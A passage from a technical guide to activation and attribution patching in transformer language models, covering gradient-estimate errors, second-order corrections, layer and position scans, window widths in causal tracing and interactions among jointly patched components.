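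The exact effects are not zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a patch lowers the logit difference from 2 to 1. The probability of the right answer falls from 0.881 to 0.731, which gives a KL divergence of 0.067. Any smooth distance from the clean output has the same problem, because the distance is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero.

One solution is to use the logit difference. Another is to take the gradient on the corrupted run, where p and q differ. If neither suits the study, the researcher can use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted values. In the two-token example, averaging just two gradients, taken a quarter and three quarters of the way along, gives 0.066. The method also handles saturation. In the sigmoid example, averaging over four evenly spaced points gives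 −0.86, and over eight points −0.997.

Zhang and Wang distinguish two versions. The first moves one component at a time and leaves the others clean, so it converges to the exact effect with enough steps, but it takes a lot of compute. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, whereas patching every head exactly takes 1,024 forward passes.

Edge attribution patching applies attribution patching to the connections between components. Its variant with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, moves all components together, so the compute it needs depends only on the number of steps. Moving them together also means that each score reflects interactions with other components that are already partly corrupted, so a difference between an EAP-IG score and the exact effect of a single patch is not always an error.

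EAP-IG often finds better circuits than plain edge attribution patching, but not by every measure. In six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested, its circuits always recovered more of the model's performance. The circuits matched the full model's behaviour more closely in three combinations and less closely in the three that used Gemma-2-2B.

### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang start from the next term that the gradient estimate leaves out. Let δ be the change in a component's activation, g the gradient of the metric, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Then:

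exact effect = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution score and the second is the correction. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L is an upper bound on how quickly H varies along the patch.

The full matrix H would be far too large to compute, but only the product Hδ is needed, and a second backward pass through g·δ computes it. In Zhang and Wang's measurements, this took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as plain attribution patching, for example 1.1 seconds per prompt instead of 0.4 on GPT-2 small.

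The clearest example is L4H11, an early head in the published IOI circuit. Over 50 prompts, exact patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Its attribution score was only 0.174, ranking it 27th, so keeping the top 26 heads, the size of the published circuit, would have left it out. The correction raised its rank to 12th and its score to 0.404, still well below the effect measured by exact patching.

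Zhang and Wang also measured how the error depends on the type of component. The table gives the median relative error in per cent.

| Component | Model | Attribution patching | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | GPT-2 small | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Attention head output | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Neuron, before its activation function | Pythia-410M | 35.2 | 11.7 |
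| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4 | 13.6 |
| Full MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6 | 15.7 |

These figures support earlier advice. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function, because the rest of the network is then closer to linear. Nanda expected the estimate to be worse for whole layers and residual streams, where a patch changes more at once.

The medians understate the error for the components that matter most. For the five heads with the largest exact effects, the average error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in exact effects, depending on the model and task. This error was highest on factual questions, where the correction helped least. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the correction reduced the error only from 53% to 51%. Some of the reported error may not come from the linear approximation. On the IOI task in Pythia-410M,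 integrating the gradient for each head separately left an error of 17% with 10 steps and 18% with 35, although more steps should bring the estimate closer to the exact effect.

If δ is large, a single correction can be too small or too large, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into several steps and apply the correction at each one. The methods compare as follows in the sigmoid example.

| Method | Estimated change in the attention weight | Backward passes |
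|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.9993 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean value | −0.0054 | 1 |
| Gradient with second-order correction | −0.048 | 2 |
| Second-order correction in five steps | −0.95 | 10 |
| Average gradient over eight points | −0.997 | 8 |
| Recomputed softmax | −0.9993 | 1 |

The single correction barely helps because the curve at 8 is nearly flat and nearly straight. It works much better on the KL divergence, which has a zero first-order term but nonzero curvature. In the two-token example, the second-order term alone gives 0.052, while the exact value is 0.067.

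Zhang and Wang argue that AtP* and similar corrections can't remove most of the error, because they only address the nonlinearity nearest the component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. On Pythia-410M, their version of AtP* reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%. This comparison may understate how well AtP* works, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation, and their description of GradDrop differs from the original. They also scored head outputs, to which the correction for queries and keys doesn't apply.

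Computing the correction for all components at once, by multiplying H by all the changes together, gives each component its own curvature term plus its interactions with all the others. Separate corrections need one product per component, which for attention heads takes more compute than patching them exactly.

### Why near-zero scores need an absolute error

To decide which scores to distrust, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the attribution score:

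reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |g·δ|)

A value well below 1 suggests the attribution score is accurate, while a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the score. L4H11 had a value of 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose relative error exceeded 50%. It flagged 40% of all components, but only about a third of those had such an error.

The ratio is a poor guide when every attribution score is low, because its denominator is close to zero. Suppose two components both score 0.0001 logits, and their corrections are 0.001 and 0.5. Their ratios are 10 and 5,000, so the check flags both, but only the second component could matter. If the attribution score is exactly zero, as with the KL divergence, the ratio is undefined.

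Zhang and Wang advise using absolute error bounds in such cases. Their formula limits the error to at most ½|δᵀHδ| + L‖δ‖³/6. Adding this error bound to the absolute attribution score gives an upper bound on the magnitude of the exact effect, in the units of the metric, which can be compared with the total effect. If the upper bound is 0.01 logits and the total effect is 4 logits, the component can be dismissed.

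L is unknown, so Zhang and Wang estimate it by computing Hδ at the start, middle and end of the patch. The resulting limit on the remainder held for 82% of head-prompt combinations in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It fails in the sigmoid example, where the curvature is nearly zero at all three points. The estimated limit there is 0.03, but the error left after the correction is 0.95. A valid L would give a limit of about 10, which is useless for a weight that can't change by more than 1.

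Absolute bounds are therefore better for ranking low-scoring components than for ruling them out. Components with large corrections should be patched exactly, while those with small corrections are probably unimportant unless they act through an attention weight that is saturated on both prompts.

### Compensation inside the softmax

Since attention weights add up to 1, lowering the weight on one position raises the others. If two positions hold the same information, the head can stop attending to one and still produce nearly the same output. The gradient for either position's raw score is then close to zero, and so is the exact effect of changing only one score. The estimate is accurate for each position alone, but it doesn't show that the two matter together.

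GIM (Edin et al., 2025) changes the backward pass to leave out this compensation. According to Zhang and Wang, it removes a term in the softmax gradient that leads to systematic underestimation. In their general comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%, but it was less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 specific tasks. For factual questions on Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for plain attribution patching.

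Zhang and Wang note that GIM is meant to find faithful circuits, not to estimate single effects accurately. This may explain the poor results, because exact patching of one component leaves the compensation in place. A component with a high GIM score and a low exact effect may be worth testing for redundancy.

### Learning the error from exact measurements

Exact patching of some components can also show how wrong the other scores are likely to be. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the errors on a single prompt tend to share a sign. Their method, Guided-AP, patches a small sample of components from across the attribution ranking. It adds the sample's median error to every unchecked score and uses the remaining exact measurements on the top-ranked components.

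The method was tested on individual MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, using 256 exact measurements per layer. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to checking the top scores. A sample of 32 or 64 neurons was enough, and 128 brought no consistent improvement.

In one control experiment, they corrected the remaining neurons' scores using the median error of the top-scoring neurons instead of a sample from all ranks. This increased the average error in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled it on the IOI task in Gemma-2-9B. Checking high scores is therefore a poor way to estimate the errors in low ones.

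Guided-AP can't reveal an individual important component that the scan missed unless that component is in the sample. Adding the same number to all unchecked scores leaves their order unchanged. But a shared error can matter when many scores are added up. If the scores of 14,000 neurons are each too low by 0.0002 logits, their sum is too low by 2.8 logits. The sample would show this error even though no individual score looks wrong.

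The method can also learn a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. For attention heads on factual questions, these corrections reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. On the IOI task, they increased the error by 52% in one of those models, Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues consider this increase consistent with selection bias, because the corrections were learned mostly from measurements of heads with high attribution scores.

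### When the estimate fails for a whole scan

Attribution patching usually misses only individual components. Zhang and Wang found that eight of its ten highest-scoring heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small were also in the top ten by exact patching. Kramár and colleagues likewise describe the false negatives that remained under AtP* as a small minority. If every score is near zero, it therefore makes sense to look first for a shared cause, most obviously the gradient of the metric with respect to the logits, which is a factor in every score. A saturated attention weight can have a similar effect if most of the information passes through it, but heads that write directly to the output should still score noticeably higher.

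Some papers also report that the approximation failed across a whole analysis. *Failure by Interference*, the study of closing parentheses, tried approximations such as edge attribution patching in preliminary work and found no circuits with reasonable faithfulness. It then used exact patching to score the attention heads one by one, and kept all MLP layers in the circuit. It counted a circuit as faithful if its average score was at least 0.9.

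The failed attempts are weak evidence against the gradient estimate, because the study gives no figures for them. The two approaches also differed in whether they kept every MLP layer, and keeping them all makes it easier for a circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour, whichever method ranks the heads. Still, switching was sensible for a study that needed only head scores, which can be computed exactly with a manageable amount of compute.

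### A procedure for checking low scores

For a few hundred heads and short prompts, the simplest check is to run exact activation patching on every head. For larger scans, the following steps test the estimate with a fraction of the compute.

1. **Check the gradient of the metric.** Compute its gradient with respect to the final logits on the run used for scoring. If it is zero or tiny, change the metric or the starting run and repeat the scan.
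2. **Patch the top scores exactly.** Start with the 20 or so highest absolute scores. This removes false positives and may reveal effects that were underestimated. It can't show whether the rest of the list contains false negatives.
3. **Patch a random sample of the low scores exactly.** Draw it from all layers and all ranks, and record the signed error as well as its size. Thirty to sixty components per type are a reasonable start, given the results for Guided-AP.
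4. **Add the suspicious cases.** These include components whose activation changes a lot while the gradient is near zero, heads whose attention differs sharply between the prompts, and components with a large second-order correction. Keep them separate from the random sample, which would otherwise no longer represent the low scores as a whole.
5. **Patch all coarse components exactly.** These are the full outputs of the attention and MLP layers. They are few, and the gradient estimate is least reliable for them.

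If the sampled components with low scores have exact effects that are substantial relative to the total effect, the estimate has failed. The next step is to repeat the scan with exact patching or with the correction that fits the cause of the failure. If the sample agrees with the estimates but some whole layers have large effects, the scan may have missed a few important components, or the effect may be spread over many components with small individual effects. If the whole layers have small effects too, a better gradient estimate is unlikely to change the result.

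A random sample will usually reveal widespread errors but can easily miss a rare exception. If one of 124 low-scoring heads has a large effect, a sample of 20 has a 16% chance of including it. Kramár and colleagues also developed a test that uses random subsets to put an upper bound on the size of such a missed effect.

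## Scanning layers, positions and component types

When the prompts have a clear total effect and exact patching confirms the low scores, the effect may run through parts of the network that the scan didn't cover. A wider scan can locate it, because the difference between the two runs has to get from the changed word to the final logits by some route.

### States and contributions

At each token position, layer l updates the residual stream by addition:

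h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the sum of the attention heads' outputs, and m(l) is the MLP's output. A state scan patches h(l), while a contribution scan patches a(l), m(l) or a single head's share of a(l).

The residual stream state at a position contains everything the embedding and earlier layers have added there, up to and including layer l, so patching it tests whether the relevant information is present after that layer. Patching a layer's contribution replaces only what that layer adds, so the scores are usually much smaller. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches, such as the residual stream, and then moving to finer components. This is especially useful after a scan with low scores, because if there is a total effect, a scan of the states must have a high score somewhere.

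### Why the full state always gives the total effect

Suppose a researcher runs the corrupted prompt and replaces the state after layer l at every position with the clean state. Layer l+1 computes its output from these states and nothing else, and so do all the layers after it. Every later activation therefore equals its value in the clean run, and so does the metric:

Y(corrupted; h(l) at all positions ← clean) − Y(corrupted) = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted) = total effect

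The same argument applies to noising, at every layer and for every task. A plot of this score against depth is a flat line at 100%, so it can't show which layers do the relevant computation. It is a good test of the code, since any other value points to a mistake such as misaligned positions.

Patching each position separately shows where the effect is at each layer. Before the first layer, patching the changed words gives the total effect. After the last layer, patching the final position gives the total effect, because the model predicts from that state alone. In the layers between, the effect has to move from the changed words to the final position.

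In Nanda's IOI example, the changed word is the tenth of 14 tokens. The positions before it always score zero, so only five positions can have nonzero scores. Scanning those five positions across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small takes 60 forward passes per prompt pair. The table shows what such a scan might look like under denoising. The figures are invented and are percentages of the total effect.

| State patched | Second name | Three words between | Final word | All positions together |
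|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After layer 5 | 95 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| After layer 7 | 35 | 1 | 14 | 100 |
| After layer 9 | 3 | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| After layer 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The effect moves from the second name to the final word between layers 6 and 9. Only attention moves information between positions, so the attention heads at the final word in these layers are the natural place to start.

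The change in recovery from one layer to the next matters more than its level at any one layer. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of a number comparison task, placed the step that reads out the answer at layer 20 because recovery at the last token rose most there, from 0.09 to 0.55. It then patched that layer's heads one by one and used the result of patching the whole attention output as a reference.

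### When every position scores low

After layer 7 in the table, the separate scores add up to only 50%, although patching all positions together gives 100%. The missing 50% comes from an interaction between positions. Some heads may already have copied the information to the final word, while others have yet to read it from the second name. Restoring only one position leaves the other corrupted, so the two positions supply conflicting information.

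Noising has the opposite problem when several positions hold the same information and later heads can use any of them. With five such positions, every score in a middle layer could be close to zero even though the layer contains the information.

Researchers can address this by patching a set of positions together, such as the changed word and everything after it except the final word. Patching all positions must give a score of 100%, so they can enlarge the set until the score approaches that value.

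*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (2024), a study of a model that matches images to captions, measures localisation in a layer by the standard deviation of the scores across positions. If one of ten positions restores everything and the others restore nothing, the standard deviation is 0.3. If each position restores a tenth, it is 0. The standard deviation is also 0 if no position restores anything alone, so the average score should be reported too.

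### Where information is and where the model computes it

A high state score after layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 contributed anything, since the state may only carry what layer 3 wrote. Causal tracing is the best-known attempt to separate a layer's own contribution from what earlier layers wrote. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They added noise to the embeddings of the subject (such as "The Space Needle"), as described earlier, and then restored selected clean activations.

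The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token recovered the most at layer 15 of 48, where it regained 8.7 percentage points, or 47% of that drop. Restoring that token's embedding doesn't recover the full drop because the noise affects every token of the subject, and the others stay noisy.

To find out which layers the effect depended on, Meng and colleagues restored states again while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. The early states therefore depended on the middle MLP layers to affect the output. Freezing the attention outputs did not cause a similar loss.

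A state can also score low because other positions have already received the relevant information from earlier states. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) studied this with 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It looked for the earliest layer whose state at the subject could replace all later states there without changing the answer. This layer averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen.

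They then inserted that state into all later layers and put a different subject's state into the earlier layers. LLaMA failed to give the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%, so the finished state was often not enough without the states that led up to it.

Layer scans on other tasks need similar caution. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) patched clean activations into one layer at a time to repair failures on perturbed prompts. In Llama-3-8B, the effect peaked at layer 1, but the signal that predicted failure formed late in the network. In Qwen2.5-14B, patches in the early and middle thirds of the layers repaired 73% and 71% of failures, and patches in the last third repaired 42%. Random patches also repaired 20.5%, so part of each figure may depend little on the information in the patch.

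### What a scan of heads or features leaves out

A scan that covers only attention heads, or only learned features, can be uniformly low because the difference passes through something it doesn't score.

| Part left out | How this lowers the scores | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layers | Many heads may each deliver a little of the input while a few MLP layers compute the answer. | Patch each layer's MLP output. |
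| Embeddings | If the last word differs, its embedding can affect the logits without passing through any head. | Patch the embeddings of the changed words. |
| Other positions | A scan of the final position misses work done at the changed word. | Patch each position from the changed word onward. |
| Reconstruction error | Learned features only approximate an activation, and the remainder may carry the effect. | Score the remainder as one more component. |

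Gradient estimates allow an exact check of the last row. An activation equals the sum of its features' contributions plus an error term, so its attribution score equals the sum of the features' scores plus the error term's score. If the features' scores add up to 0.1 logits and the whole activation scores 1.0, the error term accounts for the other 0.9.

Patching all heads together doesn't show whether the MLP layers matter. The MLP layers recompute their outputs from the patched heads, so the effect of those changes is included in the heads' joint effect. Separating the two contributions requires holding the MLP outputs fixed while patching the heads, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment.

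A contribution may also score low because the residual stream around it is still corrupted. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* found that writing a single clean head into a corrupted stream at layer 14 had almost no effect. It therefore restored each head together with the state after layer 13 at the same position, and used the effect of restoring that state alone as the baseline.

### Arithmetic

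A scan of only attention heads would miss most of the computation on an addition task. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), GPT-J relies mainly on MLP layers at the last token to compute a sum. Patching eleven of its 28 MLP layers, all between layers 14 and 27, gave 95% of the effect of patching all 28. This percentage doesn't measure the MLP layers' share of the total effect.

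*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found that attention and MLP layers had similarly distinct roles in LLaMA 3 and Olmo 2. Patching the attention output of specific layers greatly raised the probability of the inserted result, which indicated where information about the operands arrived. The study then searched the MLP layers after that point for neurons that add individual digits.

The sharpness of an MLP peak can depend on the metric. An earlier study of arithmetic in GPT-J divided the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's very pronounced peak but traced it to this denominator, which is tiny when the corrupted prompt contains different numbers.

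Reading out an answer from an MLP layer's output doesn't show that the model needs the layer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic circuit in which the output of the layer-31 MLP points most strongly to the answer. Zeroing that MLP lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%, while zeroing the layer-20 MLP, whose output barely points to the answer, lowered it to 73.7%.

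The same study calls the layer-29 MLP redundant because patching it never changed the answer. But the patch raised the alternative answer's logit by about 1.3, so a scan using logit differences would have shown an effect.

Some studies knowingly leave out the MLP layers. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined how Gemma-2 9B learns from examples to add one to every sum. Its early patching experiments showed that MLP layers were critical at certain positions, but its main analysis covers only attention heads. The paper suggests that the heads may pass on the instruction to add one and that later layers carry it out.

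### Factual recall across models

In Meng and colleagues' contribution scan, MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject and that later attention layers move the result to the prompt's last token.

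Later scans have complicated this account. Choe, Cho and colleagues traced facts through 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In most GPT and LLaMA models, the early MLP layers had the largest effects. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects.

Choe and colleagues got a different result in a second experiment, where they restored the clean state but put back the corrupted output of the attention or MLP layers that had scored highest. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

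| Model | Corrupted attention output | Corrupted MLP output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

Choe and colleagues conclude that this intervention fails to suppress attention because information can take other routes. They rely instead on a third experiment, which zeroed attention or MLP outputs over five layers at a time. In the Qwen models, zeroing attention outputs in early layers greatly reduced the share of the top 50 predictions that were related to the subject.

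Another explanation is that early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens, and MLP layers then look up the facts. Restoring the attention output would have a large effect because the MLP layers can use it. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up to the GPT-2 XL study, offers this explanation for GPT-J, which also has strong early attention effects. Freezing GPT-J's attention outputs suggested that they were not an important mediator of the recall itself. Zeroing outputs can't rule out this explanation for Qwen, because a model that can't recognise the subject also won't produce related words.

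*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found the early MLP site in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words and attend in both directions. The peak was weaker than in the left-to-right models, even at matched levels of confidence, which suggests that recall is more spread out in LLaDA and Dream.

In mixture-of-experts models, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) first scanned the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which pointed to layer 44, and then traced part of the effect to one recurring expert there. Starting with individual experts would have required computing far more scores, most of them for experts that the model didn't use.

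### Windows of neighbouring layers

Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output had "generally negligible effects". They plotted the joint effect of layers l−4 to l+5 at layer l, so the MLP peak at layer 17 is the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. It isn't directly comparable with the peak of the state scan, which came from restoring a single vector.

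Zhang and Nanda tested how much the windows contribute to the peak. They patched each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL alone, added up the single effects within each window, and compared the sum with the effect of patching the window jointly. With noise and probability, as in the original study, the joint peak exceeded the summed peak by these factors:

| Window width | Joint peak divided by summed peak |
|---|---|
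| 3 layers | 1.40 |
| 5 layers | 1.75 |
| 10 layers | 1.59 |

Across other metrics and corruptions, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. The single-layer scan had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. When a researcher restores one layer, later layers still add outputs based partly on corrupted information, and restoring a window of layers replaces those outputs too. Alternatively, several layers may perform a crucial step that none can complete alone.

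The choice of metric can produce the same pattern even if the layers don't interact. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of −6 and restoring each of five layers adds 1. If only two answers are possible, restoring one layer raises the probability of the right answer from 0.0025 to 0.0067. The five single effects add up to 0.021, but restoring all five layers together raises the probability by 0.27. In logits, the joint effect and the sum are both 5. The choice of metric can't explain all of Zhang and Nanda's results, since they saw similar gaps with the logit difference.

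Even perfectly additive effects can create a peak, because windows near the ends contain fewer layers. In a 12-layer model, Meng and colleagues' window covers six layers when centred on layer 0, ten on layer 4, 5 or 6, and five on layer 11. The plot would therefore rise towards the middle and fall again even if every layer contributed equally.

Patching a contiguous window of layers is also limited because the layers a model needs may not be adjacent. Hochman and colleagues searched for minimal sets of layers that must process the subject for the model to recall a fact. These sets skipped at least one layer in 33% of cases in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen. A contiguous window can therefore include layers that do nothing for the task, so patching chosen groups of layers is a better test of which ones matter.

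They also found a second set of sufficient layers, usually deeper in the network, for more than 80% of facts. It is unclear whether the model normally uses these layers. Counterfactual activations in the skipped layers affected how deep the second set ended.

### Choosing and reporting the width

Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. The researcher can then try windows of, for instance, 2, 4 and 8 layers to find the narrowest one with a substantial effect. Removing one layer at a time from that window shows which of its layers contribute.

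The width of the layer window has to suit the depth of the model. Ten layers are 21% of GPT-2 XL but 83% of GPT-2 small, so a ten-layer window hardly localises anything in the smaller model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) compared causal traces of models with 28 to 48 layers and found that the groups of layers involved in recall grew roughly in proportion to depth. It also tried five smaller Pythia models, but these assigned almost no probability to the right answer even on the clean prompt, so there was no effect to trace at any width.

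Widening the window of layers doesn't compensate for an unsuitable corruption. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) found no causal layers using standard causal tracing with noise on the image and text tokens, even with windows of ten layers. With a modified tracing method, it identified early MLP layers as causal using a window of only one layer.

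A report of a window scan should give

- the width, both in layers and as a share of the model's depth;
- whether the plotted layer is the start or the centre of the window, and what happens at the edges;
- the sum of the single-layer effects next to the joint effect;
- the component type and token positions patched.

*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read values from bar charts, patches windows of two and four layers, moving them one layer at a time and leaving out incomplete windows at the edges. It plots each result at the window's centre, with layer positions scaled so that the first layer is 0 and the last is 1. It treats a larger effect in a wider window as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that all the layers in the window do the same thing.

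Peaks can also occur at different locations for different prompts, which makes an averaged scan look flatter than the individual ones. In Meng and colleagues' data, the best MLP window for each fact raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, but the best single location across all facts reached 15.0%. Part of this gap comes from selection, because picking the best of many windows for each fact favors those that scored high by chance.

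*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of five layers and found many peaks outside the middle layers, including at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20. The peaks also did little to predict where a fact could be edited. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits to the MLP weights worked, and adding the tracing score raised this only to 94.8%. Editing a layer with a low score can therefore still work well.

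## Patching components in groups

Even a scan that covers the right parts of the network and uses exact patching may find no component that stands out, possibly because many components each contribute a little. If 100 heads contribute 0.03 logits each, each is hard to tell from noise, but patching all of them together changes the metric by 3 logits, assuming the effects are additive. A joint patch takes one forward pass per prompt pair, regardless of group size.

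The effects often don't add up, so a joint effect needs to be compared with the effects of the group's members.

### The joint effect and the sum of single effects

The comparison is a subtraction:

interaction within G = joint effect of G − sum of the single effects of its members

If the joint effect is close to the sum of the single effects, the components contribute more or less independently. A large joint effect made up of many small single effects then means that the behaviour is spread over the group. The joint effect may be larger than the sum because, for instance, the components can replace one another. If it is smaller, the single effects overlap, as in a chain where patching the first component already removes the second's input.

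All the effects must be exact and signed, and come from the same prompts, metric and type of replacement. Absolute values would inflate the sum, and the shared errors of gradient estimates, described earlier, would add up in it. It is best to compute the difference for each prompt pair and then average, which also gives its standard error.

The table gives three examples from GPT-2 small, in logits.

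| Group | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers 1 and 2, completing a year with a later one | 0.89 | 1.11 | +0.22 |
| Eleven name movers and backup heads, IOI | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |
| All 26 heads of the published circuit, IOI | 5.66 | 4.75 | −0.91 |

The first and last rows use measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, and the middle row comes from *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). In the middle row, the joint effect is almost twice the sum. A random set of the same size was approximately additive, so the excess is specific to the heads in that row. Interactions also occur between different types of component. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) made the same subtraction for a head and an MLP layer in three circuits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found a non-negligible interaction each time.

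Positive and negative interactions can cancel, so a difference near zero doesn't prove that the components are independent. On the year task, MLP layer 0 has negative interactions with layers 1, 2 and 3 (−0.29 to −0.39), while layer 2 has positive ones with layers 1 and 3. The six pairwise interactions among these four layers add up to −0.73. Someone who tested only the whole group could conclude that the layers form a simple chain and miss that layer 2 partly compensates for layers 1 and 3.

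### Where the interactions come from

Vaidvanathan and colleagues start with a single component. Its output joins a residual stream that also carries everything the component didn't produce, which they call the bypass. In a denoising run the bypass is corrupted, and in a noising run it is clean. They show that the denoising effect is the pure indirect effect, meaning the effect that passes through the component alone, and that noising measures something more:

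noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

interaction = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted; h ← clean) − Y(clean; h ← corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction is strongly negative for the name mover L9H9 and strongly positive for the S-inhibition head L8H6. L8H6 has the largest noising effect of all 144 heads, 1.214 logits, but a denoising effect of −0.021, because restoring an S-inhibition head can't bring back a name that is missing from the corrupted prompt. The nine earlier heads that help detect the repeated name follow the same pattern. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26 heads, while denoising ranks only one of them that high. If every score in a denoising scan is low, some of the components may therefore work only in combination. Running a noising scan on the same heads takes little compute and may reveal them.

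The size of the interaction depends on three things:

interaction = δ_hᵀ H̄ δ_b

Here δ_h is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_b is the change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the metric over the region between the four runs. The interaction disappears if either change is zero or if the later layers respond linearly, so it should be small when the two prompts are very similar. The rank correlations between noising and denoising scores across attention heads fit this prediction.

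| Task | Corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word switches between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Gendered wording changed | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Later year | Year ending replaced with 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
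| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Later year | Year ending replaced with 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Both directions of patching give practically the same ranking when the correlation is 0.996, but at 0.15 a head's rank in one scan barely predicts its rank in the other. A scan can be incomplete even when the two directions agree closely. With swapped names, the induction head L5H5 falls outside the top 26 under noising, although it ranks second with unrelated names.

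A method that finds every component in an artificial test model may still miss components in a trained one. Some benchmarks use Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into transformer weights, so that the true circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and prompt pair that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested.

For a group, there is a further interaction term for every subset with at least two members. With three components:

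joint effect of A, B and C = A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC

The single letters stand for single noising effects, the pairs for pairwise interactions, and the last term for any effect that appears only when the researcher patches all three. A group of 12 has 4,083 interaction terms, and a group of 26 has about 67 million. One joint patch measures their total but can't show which subsets contribute to it.

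In the full decomposition for the 26 circuit heads, the denoising effects add up to 3.51 logits and the heads' individual interactions with the rest of the model add up to 2.15, which gives the 5.66 in the first table. Interactions among the heads contribute −0.91, so the joint effect is 4.75.

### Why a larger group can have a smaller effect

Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than noising the 26 circuit heads alone did. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it was not an artefact of averaging. The interaction between the circuit and the other 118 heads was −2.52 logits.

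Noising the 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised. When only the circuit is noised, the other heads still process the original names and push the model towards the wrong one. Noising them too removes this push. The model then behaves as it does on the corrupted prompt, where neither name appears and there is little reason to prefer either.

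Individual heads can also reduce a group's joint effect. Noising the two negative name movers raises the logit difference by 1.25 and 0.83, so adding them to a group offsets part of the damage from its other members. The harm the negative name movers do depends on the S-inhibition heads, and noising one of these, L8H6, halves it. When heads form a chain, those added to the group later contribute less than their single effects. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name have negative interactions, the largest being −0.503 between L8H6 and L5H5.

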